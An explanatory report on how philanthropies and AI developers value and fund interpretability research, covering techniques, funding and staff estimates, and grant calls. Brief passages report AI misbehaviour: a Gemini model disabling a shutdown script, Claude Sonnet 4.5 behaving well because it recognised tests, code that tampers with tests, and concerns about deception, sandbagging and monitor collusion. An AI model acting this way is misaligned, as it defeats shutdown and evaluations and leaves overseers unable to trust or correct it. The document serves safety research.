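# How Funders and AI Developers Judge the Returns on Interpretability Research

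## What is interpretability research, and what could count as a return on it?

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI model behaves as it does by studying the computations inside it. Researchers were already asking in the 1980s what the units of small neural networks had learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the research from that period through image recognition to the large language models behind today's chatbots. The part of the field that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms is called mechanistic interpretability.

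Foundations, government bodies and AI companies pay for interpretability research largely because they hope it will make AI systems safer. Barez and colleagues build their survey around whether it does. Anyone paying for it also has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere, which depends on what they count as a return.

### Why a trained model is opaque

A language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers arranged in large matrices. It uses these numbers to process text through many layers of arithmetic and predict the next word. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the predictions, and the model's abilities emerge in the process. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need only design the training process, and that in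 almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, contrasts AI systems with ordinary software. When a character in a video game speaks a line, a programmer put the line there. AI systems are instead "grown more than they are built", a phrase Amodei borrows from Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic. Amodei runs the company, which develops the Claude models.

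A developer can read every number in its own model, but the numbers come without labels. The obvious units to label are neurons (a neuron is a single unit in the network, and its output for a given input is its activation), but only some of them stand for one thing, as early researchers hoped they all would. Most, Amodei writes, respond to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

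A model may not solve a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. A model's explanation of its method also may not match what it does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. When asked to explain the sum, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

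### The main techniques

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to deal with superposition. An SAE is a small network trained to describe the activations at some point in a model as a combination of features from a very long list. A penalty during training keeps nearly all the features at zero for any one input. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and name it accordingly, or have another AI model name it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei says this found over 30 million features. One feature found with SAEs represents genres of music that express discontent. Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts, so the list would be far from complete.

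To build a linear probe, a researcher picks a property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and fits a simple classifier to the model's activations on both. The probe can then run alongside the model and raise a flag when it detects the property. Open Philanthropy (2025), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, cites a probe that detects when a model is writing code that tampers with a test instead of passing it honestly. However, finding information in the activations does not establish that the model uses it, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations.

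Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Researchers find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, add or subtract a multiple of it, and observe the output. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Circuit tracing follows features through the network to see how one leads to the next. In one example, Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which led to Austin. The model might have memorised the whole question, so the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model relied on the middle step. In March 2025, Anthropic said that the method took a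 few hours of human effort even for a prompt of only tens of words, and that it captured only a fraction of the computation.

All of these techniques are white-box, meaning they need the model's weights or internal activations. Black-box techniques use only inputs and outputs, which is sometimes enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives an example. In one experiment, the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and rewrote the prompt so that shutdown took absolute priority. This stopped the behaviour without any need to examine activations.

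Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, does not fit neatly into either category. It changes a model's weights but does not require anyone to understand them, and Open Philanthropy groups it with prompting as a baseline that white-box steering has to beat. The case for white-box work rests on situations where a model's behaviour is misleading. Amodei compares testing a model for deception from the outside to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which has some use but is clearly unreliable.

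### Who pays, and what they might get

Philanthropic funders such as Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences make grants to universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. The research organisation Apollo Research compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues for Schmidt Sciences. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute spend public money on their own researchers and on grants. AI developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ teams who can work on models whose weights outsiders can't see. At least five things could reasonably count as a return for one or more of these groups.

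Scientific understanding is the most obvious return. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, which is a demanding standard. The California swap meets it in a small way. Interpretability may also teach us about subjects other than AI. A model that predicts protein structure better than any human-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not yet know.

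Someone paying to solve a problem will want a tool that beats its baseline, meaning the best competing method. In its 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy said it would fund applications of white-box techniques only if they were compared with the strongest black-box methods, though it noted that combining the two might beat either alone. Results so far depend a good deal on the set-up. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come close to a fine-tuning baseline on the same benchmark once a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This only partly restores the case for SAEs, since one of their attractions was that they needed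 no labelled examples.

For a developer, the most important return may be a changed decision about training or release. Orgad and colleagues similarly define an "action" as a decision that people would not have taken without the insight. Such decisions are hard to document. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered against that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* presents the episode as interpretability researchers repairing a broken evaluation. A repaired evaluation gives better evidence to whoever decides on the release, but that doesn't show that they decided differently.

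Some funding goes towards growing the research field. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Developers can support that growth without making grants. For example, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a software library that lets outsiders trace circuits in models with public weights. Whether growth is a benefit depends on what the new researchers work on. Nanda, who helped found the field, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead.

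Companies can count commercial advantage as a return on interpretability research. Some buyers cannot use a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and that competitors who disliked this should invest more themselves. A foundation would have little reason to value that advantage unless it draws private money into the research.

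The Golden Gate research succeeded as science but did much less well as a source of useful tools. Researchers had a hypothesis about what a feature represented, turned the feature up, and saw the effect they expected. To find out whether steering was also useful, Anthropic's researchers tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in the same model. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports mixed results. Moderate steering left the model's general abilities largely intact, while strong steering sometimes made it unusable. Within the moderate range, turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%, though the feature had no evident connection to age. Two other features, for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, did reduce bias across all nine categories tested.

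In a small side experiment in an Anthropic study, prompting was about as well targeted as steering on questions about abortion and immigration. Open Philanthropy later cited the study as finding that steering to reduce bias did not outperform prompting. Anthropic was more cautious, calling the comparison limited and asking for more comprehensive studies.

### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and the next dollar

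Most of those who pay for interpretability research want outcomes, which are problems that someone found in a model, or prevented, because of the work. Inputs (money and staff) and outputs (papers, software and lists of features) are easier to count but further from what these payers want. A larger field is hard to classify because it is an output for the funder who paid to train the new researchers and an input for everyone who hires them.

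Interpretability research can produce many outputs without producing outcomes. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team concludes that it would have progressed faster had it tested them on concrete tasks. Outcomes are harder to measure than outputs. A prevented problem leaves no record, and a problem that researchers did find counts fully in favour of interpretability only if a cheaper method would have missed it.

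A field that has produced good outcomes may still be a poor use of additional money. The average return is the total benefit so far divided by the total spent, whereas the marginal return is the benefit of a little more spending now. The two differ because people tend to take the best opportunities first. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the returns to working on a problem most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. On that assumption, going from $10 million to $20 million a year achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar added at the higher level does a tenth as much good.

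Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority, though it still thought them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team doubted that SAEs were useful enough to justify the field's level of investment in them.

Returns may not always diminish as spending grows. If a partial account of a model were nearly worthless and a complete one gave developers the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for, the last dollars spent would bring a larger return than the first. Amodei, however, thinks every advance adds something to the ability to diagnose a model's problems.

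### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Several philanthropies estimate marginal returns by judging a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. The encyclopaedia entry *ITN framework* credits Holden Karnofsky with developing this test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes importance as how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, neglectedness as how much attention and money it already receives, and tractability as whether more funding could produce significant progress.

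The funder's example is lead poisoning, which causes over 1.5 million deaths a year but received only about $10–15 million in annual philanthropic funding before Coefficient Giving launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Remedies also existed. After authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

80,000 Hours turns the test into a product of three terms, which it calls scale, solvability and neglectedness:

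good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The intermediate units cancel. As an invented example, if the world spends $100 million a year on a problem and doubling that would solve 10% of it, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and would solve roughly 0.1% of the problem. If the world spent $10 million a year instead, and doubling that would still solve 10%, the same $1 million would solve about 1%.

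The calculation uses expected values, so a one-in-ten chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as being certain to solve a tenth of it. That suits a field that Anthropic counts among its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments". The calculation also depends heavily on the solvability term, which 80,000 Hours calls the hardest to score because it requires a forecast. Coefficient Giving now places somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, and significantly more on importance. Other things being equal, that shift favours research with high stakes and uncertain prospects.

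The test is hard to apply to interpretability because it compares problems, and interpretability is a method. A funder who scored undetected deception by AI systems as important and neglected would still have to choose between SAEs, probes and better black-box tests. Neglectedness is also hard to measure, because it requires adding up what everyone already spends on interpretability, including grants, public programmes and the payrolls of companies that are not known to publish their safety budgets by research area.

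## How much money and staff does interpretability receive?

Nobody appears to publish a total for interpretability spending. The public record consists of a few grants with interpretability in their names, much larger totals for AI safety as a whole, and indirect measures such as staff numbers and paper counts. The indirect measures suggest that interpretability makes up between a fifth and a little over a quarter of visible technical safety research, but they can't be reliably converted into dollars.

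### The largest philanthropic funder

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, and it keeps a public database of its grants. In October 2024, an outside analyst took every grant in the database filed under risks from advanced AI, excluded those for policy, and sorted the rest by research area, usually based on the grant's name alone.

By the analyst's count, Open Philanthropy had given $28 million to technical safety in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. Grants for other technical safety work fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analyst projected $10.8 million for 2024.

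Interpretability belongs to "everything else", which received the remaining 32%, or about $9 million, in roughly the first ten months of 2024. It shared that money with robustness, value alignment, forecasting, field-building and several other areas, so it received less than $9 million, and possibly much less. A more exact figure is hard to reach by sorting grants by name, because a grant for a university lab's general work may pay for interpretability without mentioning it, and a grant that does mention it may also pay for other things. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger, to cover interpretability research, course materials and a mentorship programme.

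Open Philanthropy's own total for 2024 is much higher. It reported committing roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year, with its technical team spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents. The analyst's figure for benchmarks is fairly close to that, since 68% comes to $19 million, or about $23 million by December at the same pace. Nearly all of the gap is in the other research areas, where Open Philanthropy's figures leave about $25 million and the analyst projected $10.8 million.

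Some of the missing grants may have come after October or reached the database late. The database also generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directs for donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Those donors supplied about 15% of what it raised or directed in 2024 across all causes, which is probably too little to account for the gap. Spending outside benchmarks fell by about 60% from the analyst's 2022 total according to Open Philanthropy's figures, compared with 83% in the analyst's projection.

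The drop in funding, whichever estimate is right, is weak evidence about how Open Philanthropy rated interpretability, because the reasons given for not spending more don't single out the field. The funder gives two main reasons: it had trouble hiring senior staff, and its past spending on technical safety had brought disappointing returns. It now thinks it spent too slowly, partly because it underestimated how much advances in AI had raised the potential returns to technical work. Peter Favaloro, who took over these grants in late 2024, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. He said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding.

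### Totals for AI safety in 2025 and 2026

Funding then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed just over $1 billion to all of its causes in 2025.

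These totals include security and field-building as well as technical safety, so the 2024 total is more than three times the $50 million the same funder reported for technical research. MATS, a training programme that places fellows with grantmakers and researchers, gives a narrower figure for 2025. Its *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* reports that the funder's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year. If that covers the same kind of work as the $50 million, technical safety grants tripled in a year.

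The table below compares Coefficient Giving with other large funders of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's figures are its own, while the rest come from an informal 2026 digest of public statements and include some best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
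| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

Together, these funders gave about $490 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals are rough. Some funders give through one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. The estimate for Longview doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. Funders also define AI safety differently. The OpenAI Foundation's programme, for example, covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

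None of these totals is broken down by research area, so outsiders can't tell whether interpretability funding grew at a similar rate. There is also no breakdown for the roughly $40 million that Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered in 2025, or for the £27 million that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports for its Alignment Project. The project's backers include Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic, so adding public and private totals could count some money twice.

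### Counting by research programme

Another approach is to start from the research and find out who pays for it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists active research programmes, giving the estimated staff for each and any funding publicly announced for 2023 and 2024. Its compilers were not specialists in most areas, spent about an hour on each entry, and used only public information.

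The entries for small groups are precise. They include $74,000 for Simplex, which studies the structures a system must track to predict the future, and $425,000 for a start-up selling interpretability software. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in a network during training, has $700,050. Geiger's programme has $737,000, the same amount as the Open Philanthropy grant. The largest figure is $2.6 million for interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group whose listed backers include CoreWeave and Stability AI. These five entries total about $4.6 million over two years.

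The review gives funding for mainstream mechanistic interpretability only as "Millions" and lists the leading AI companies among the funders. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), it gives "Millions?". The exact figures therefore describe the cheapest part of the field, and they omit some academic grants, such as the $562,128 over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for David Bau's research on language models at Northeastern University. That is about $280,000 a year for an established professor's group, compared with about $370,000 a year for Geiger's.

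### Staff

AI developers probably spend more on interpretability than any foundation does, though this is inferred from their large teams and the computing power they supply. In a job listing, Anthropic calls interpretability one of its "core research bets on AI safety" and describes the team as growing. Most estimates of how many people work in the field come from outsiders.

One such estimate, from 2025, is that 68 active technical safety organisations employ about 620 full-time staff, roughly double the same compiler's estimate of 300 for 2022. The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then checked their websites. Ten are listed under interpretability, with 122 staff, or about 20% of the total. Of these, 40 work at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce, which builds tools for understanding models. Goodfire is a start-up that raises money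 from investors, so the philanthropic totals above exclude it.

The 20% figure is rough because each organisation is assigned to a single category. All 40 people listed for Anthropic count towards interpretability, although the company also has teams for alignment and for stress-testing its models. Google DeepMind's 30 and OpenAI's 15 appear in other categories, so interpretability researchers at those companies are not counted under interpretability. The headcounts for individual organisations are uncertain too. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said that its figure of 10 should be about 18. They also pointed out that many academics work on safety in organisations that do not describe themselves as safety organisations.

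The 2024 review estimates staff by topic, which avoids assigning each company to a single category. It estimates that more than 100 full-time staff work on general mechanistic interpretability, 10 to 50 on SAEs, and 10 to 100 on methods that look for high-level concepts in a model. According to the review, the first group overlaps heavily with the others, so adding the estimates together would count some people more than once.

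Interpretability's share of safety staff also depends on what counts as safety research. The review estimates that over 1,000 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through further training, including training on human feedback. General mechanistic interpretability has perhaps a tenth as many. But much of the training work makes products more useful as well as safer, and if none of it counts as safety research, interpretability is one of the largest areas in the field.

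Multiplying a headcount by an average salary would not give a reliable budget. A doctoral student and a senior researcher at an AI company each count as one person, though the researcher earns far more. The researcher may also use a lot of computing power, which a headcount leaves out. Many people also divide their time. Someone who builds a linear probe for a pre-release test could reasonably count as working on interpretability, evaluations or product safeguards, and a budget that listed all three might include that person's salary three times.

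### Papers

Papers are easier to count than staff, and they show what each company's researchers work on. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* partly to help other funders avoid duplicating work that companies already do. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found the papers on the companies' websites and by searching preprint titles for certain words, then put each paper into the one category that fitted best.

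Mechanistic interpretability came second with 19 papers, or 24%, behind better use of human feedback with 31. Robustness had 10 papers, and evaluations of dangerous properties had 9. No papers were about controlling models that a developer does not trust. According to the text, Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the results list 19. The difference may come from an earlier version, which left out some relevant papers because of a coding error. With either total, Anthropic wrote roughly two thirds of them.

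That share depends on the search method. Commenting on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind wrote that the count missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He named three missing papers, two blog posts he considered comparable to Anthropic updates in the count, and two papers that would qualify under a looser definition. Delaney replied that neither search had found the papers, and that he had let each company decide what to call a paper. Anthropic's website listed its "Circuit Updates" as papers, so the count included them.

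Adding all seven items would raise interpretability to 26 of 87 papers, or 30%, and reduce Anthropic's share of the interpretability papers from two thirds to just under half. The 30% is probably too high, since specialists in other areas would presumably find missing papers too if they searched as carefully. The change in Anthropic's share matters more, because Delaney and colleagues suggest that the focus on interpretability may stem from that company's particular values and history. The fuller count makes Google DeepMind look much more committed to interpretability during those years.

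Such counts may also overstate the share of their effort that companies put into interpretability. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company can publish most interpretability research with little risk, whereas a paper on defending models against attack might help attackers. They also note that improving interpretability techniques does not require the largest models. An interpretability paper could therefore cost less than one in an area that needs a big training run, though the count does not measure computing costs.

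A later count covers more companies but gives less detail on interpretability. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gathered 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 had authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. An AI model sorted the papers into eight categories, including one for interpretability and transparency. The paper charts that category without stating its share, but finds that companies increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation.

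Counting papers is an imperfect way to track spending. Strauss and colleagues found that publications on generative AI fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held work back for competitive reasons. A company could therefore publish fewer interpretability papers while employing the same number of researchers. The dataset also excludes system cards, the documents in which developers report safety tests on new models. It therefore misses any interpretability work that appears only in system cards, which may be the work most closely tied to release decisions.

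In the most recent count, an AI model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 and identified 2,328 as AI safety papers. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, or 28%. It overtook research on adversarial attacks in 2023. Much of this work seems to come from outside the organisations and funders usually associated with AI safety. They had a confirmed connection to only 150 of the 954 safety papers checked for 2026. Universities and their ordinary research funders may therefore be paying for a good deal of interpretability research that is missing from all the totals above. Conference papers also underrepresent developers, who often publish on their own websites.

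The number of posts on those websites is another measure, though a weak one. Anthropic lists 35 posts from its interpretability team, 50 from its alignment team and 38 from the team that stress-tests its models. Interpretability accounts for 28% of these posts, but a post can be a short note or the result of many months' work. Stein-Perlman similarly objects that counting papers ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that was never written up as a paper.

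### What is published, estimated and unpublished

| Payer | Published | Estimated | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | Open Philanthropy: about $50 million for technical safety in 2024. Coefficient Giving: $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and field-building | Under $9 million for interpretability in about the first ten months of 2024, from an outside count of public grants | Interpretability's share in 2025 and 2026 |
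| Other philanthropic funders | Individual grants and some annual totals | About $140 million for AI safety in 2025 and $780 million in 2026, with some double counting | Splits by research area |
| UK government | UK AISI: £27 million in total for the Alignment Project, including partners' money | None for interpretability | Interpretability's share of the total |
| Anthropic | Anthropic: 35 interpretability posts | 40 staff in 2025, possibly including other safety researchers. Delaney and colleagues: 12 interpretability papers from January 2022 to July 2024 | Interpretability budget, including computing |
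| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Papers and blog posts | 30 and 15 technical safety staff in 2025, with no separate figure for interpretability | Safety budgets by research area, and computing costs |
| Universities | Conference papers | 28% of safety papers at three conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, including papers by companies | Spending on interpretability from general research funds |

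## How do philanthropic funders choose what interpretability work to pay for?

Philanthropic funders rarely publish how much they spend on interpretability, but they publish calls for proposals and sometimes their reasons for individual grants. In 2021, Open Philanthropy invited interpretability research with little concern for whether it would soon be useful. By 2025 it wanted much of this research to compete with cheaper methods, and in 2026 Schmidt Sciences made that a central aim of its programme. Neither funder has said how large an expected return it requires to make a grant.

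### The 2021 call

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for proposals on AI alignment, the problem of creating AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still try to do what the designers intended. Applicants could request up to $1 million over two years to work on interpretability, measuring and forecasting risks, better ways of using human feedback, or making AI truthful and honest.

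Bergal and Beckstead (2021) ran the call for proposals and had Chris Olah of Anthropic write the section on interpretability. A leading researcher is better placed to describe a field's open problems than to judge whether another field deserves the money more.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had not worked on interpretability, wrote enthusiastically about it in a comment on Olah's text. He thought that interpretability could provide compelling warnings about future risks, that many of the concrete plans for building aligned AI relied on it, and that it would quite likely help in unpredictable ways. He especially liked work in which researchers studied small parts of models without worrying too much about scaling up. A funder could later check whether any warnings had appeared, but would find it much harder to hold a grantee to unpredictable benefits.

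The grants followed in April 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) at first listed $14.5 million in grants to 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability. The funder did not publish individual amounts, but an even split would have given those six about $3.6 million together. The total later rose to $16.6 million, according to Good Ventures, and the interpretability list gained Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Most of the interpretability recipients worked at universities.

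### Stars and daggers in the 2025 call

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened its next big call for technical research, the *Request for Proposals* (2025). It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. It described 21 research areas and starred the eight it was especially eager to fund. It marked three with a dagger to show that it would set a high bar for them, and it advised anyone choosing between areas to avoid these.

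Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", the call's heading for interpretability and closely related work. Only one of the seven, applications of white-box techniques, had a star, and another, more transparent architectures, had a dagger. By comparison, four of the five areas in adversarial machine learning had stars. In that research, one team tries to make an AI system follow its rules reliably and another looks for ways to make it break them.

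A strong proposal in an unstarred area could still win a large grant, because the stars did not set budgets. But the stars probably influenced what researchers proposed as well as what the funder accepted. Open Philanthropy also warned that its choice of areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", and that its priorities would probably change. When Open Philanthropy (2025) shared its guide to the areas on a research forum, it asked readers for feedback on the priorities.

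### Near-human-level agents and superintelligence

Open Philanthropy gave two motivations for the call, and interpretability plays a different role in each. One was to make AI agents with roughly human-level abilities safe. The funder thought that such agents might take over most of the tasks knowledge workers do today within a few years, and might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users. It hoped that a more rigorous science of how AI systems think would strengthen the methods for shaping and monitoring these agents. Probes and steering directly serve this purpose, and researchers can test both on existing models.

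Open Philanthropy's other motivation was to find techniques that would still work on superintelligent systems. Most current techniques rely on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. A sufficiently capable system might deceive the people who rate its answers, or recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. The funder therefore wanted ways to predict how a model would act in new situations. It considered both making a model's internal structure understandable and theoretical approaches that would not require understanding a particular model in detail.

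Research aimed at superintelligence may take a long time to become useful. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques, though it thought there might still be enough time. It is hard to judge a grant for such research by whether the resulting methods beat prompting on a current model, because a win for prompting today is weak evidence about which method would work on a system that can deceive its overseers.

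### Research that has to compete with other methods

Open Philanthropy set the strictest test of usefulness for the starred area, applications of white-box techniques. It wrote that "few instances have been found where interpretability methods outperform black-box methods". It wanted researchers to choose a practical goal, state what data and model access each method could use, and test whether any white-box method beat the best black-box one. Stating the resources in advance matters because a method can win just by having more labelled examples.

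Applicants could try to steer a model, remove dangerous knowledge from it, or find inputs that make it misbehave. They could also try to bring out a model's full abilities during a safety test, in case it was deliberately underperforming. Open Philanthropy suggested looking for situations where prompting and fine-tuning were likely to fail, such as when a model keeps concealing information even when explicitly told to stop, or when a task needs a very long and detailed prompt. Some researchers believe that white-box steering generalises better from a small set of examples, and the funder wanted someone to test this.

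Open Philanthropy required projects to compare their methods with strong baselines. It also preferred projects that investigated failures, and projects whose measurements other researchers could reuse as a benchmark, but it didn't require either. It expected many of the goals it listed to be out of reach, because the best interpretability techniques did not describe a model's workings faithfully enough. A project whose method performed worse than prompting could therefore still produce something the funder wanted, if it explained why the method fell short.

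Activation monitoring, an unmarked area that uses probes to flag bad behaviour as a model runs, had a similar condition. The probe should be compared with a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same labels if many labelled examples are available, and with a model only prompted to look for the behaviour if there are few. A probe that performs worse on its own can still be worth having if it improves the other monitor's results.

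Probes might have an advantage over a monitoring model when that model is weaker than the one it monitors, or when the two collude. Open Philanthropy was most interested in probes that detect falsehoods, since a reliable lie detector would expose many other kinds of misbehaviour. At the time, however, Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight.

A second starred area, estimating rare misbehaviour, also relied on model internals, although the call listed it outside model transparency. If a model did something disastrous once in a billion conversations, for example, a test of a million would almost certainly miss it, but a popular product might reach a billion fairly soon. Researchers would like to estimate the probability of such an event before it happens.

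Importance sampling estimates how often a model would produce a bad output by concentrating on the inputs most likely to trigger it and then correcting for that selection. It does not need the model's activations. Activation extrapolation, a white-box method, models how the activations vary and estimates how often they would lead to the bad output. Open Philanthropy cited a comparison by Wu and Hilton in which importance sampling performed better, but it was more excited about activation extrapolation because that method may still work when a behaviour is too rare for importance sampling to find.

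### Research meant to improve basic understanding

Work in three unmarked areas, covering features, toy models and benchmarks, did not have to beat a black-box method. This work directly produces knowledge about neural networks or better ways of obtaining it, so prompting is not an obvious alternative.

Research on finding feature representations aims to identify the basic variables in a model's computation. Open Philanthropy called sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and related methods a significant breakthrough but listed serious problems with them. SAEs leave errors that seem to matter and persist as the method improves. The penalty that keeps most features at zero may also favour very specific features over general ones, and SAEs may miss anything a model represents in a more complicated way than as a direction in its activations.

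Many researchers were already adjusting SAEs to fix such problems, and Open Philanthropy wanted to broaden the search. Applicants had to say which blind spot they were addressing. Open Philanthropy also warned against "hill-climbing", or making small changes to an existing technique to raise its score on an established metric. Other things being equal, it preferred methods that differed substantially from existing ones. This is roughly a neglectedness argument applied within interpretability.

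The warning also guards against the problem Google DeepMind's team ran into when it judged SAEs by reconstruction scores. Open Philanthropy still wanted researchers to test new techniques on existing benchmarks where these were suitable, so it was objecting to research that did little more than improve the score.

It also asked researchers to check whether the model itself represents what a probe detects. A powerful probe can learn to detect a property from activations even if the model never computed that property. Researchers can test for this by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, or on activations from a suitably randomised model. If the probe does nearly as well on these controls, its success on the real data is poor evidence that the model represents the property.

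Toy models are deliberately simplified networks, often very small and trained on artificial data. Applicants to Open Philanthropy who planned to use them to explain a puzzling phenomenon in large language models had to name the phenomenon and say why it mattered. Those who planned to work out a small network's whole algorithm had to choose a network that was simple enough to understand but from which researchers were still likely to learn something new. Open Philanthropy wanted a wider range of such networks, partly because researchers may fit their methods too closely to one well-studied example. It preferred projects that would eventually connect with large models, so any safety benefit could be several steps away.

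The third area was interpretability benchmarks. Researchers have often disagreed about how to measure progress and what evidence a claim about a model's internals needs. One kind of benchmark uses networks that carry out a known algorithm, to test whether an interpretability method can recover it. But the design can favour particular methods. Open Philanthropy pointed to a benchmark whose networks carry out each step of the algorithm in a separate component. A method that can separate several computations within one component has no advantage on this benchmark, although interpreting real models may require that ability. The funder wanted benchmark designers to let training determine more of the network's structure.

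### Building models that are easier to understand

The remaining two areas would change the models. In one, externalising reasoning, researchers would train small models to do little thinking in a single pass through their layers and much more in written language, which people can read. Applicants had to propose work beyond what AI companies already had commercial reasons to do. Companies were developing models that reason in writing because such models perform well, so a grant for the same work might have changed very little.

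More transparent architectures, the area with the dagger, would replace or modify the standard design of language models. Open Philanthropy said it set a high bar for this area because the topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and because it might lack the expertise to recognise a useful proposal.

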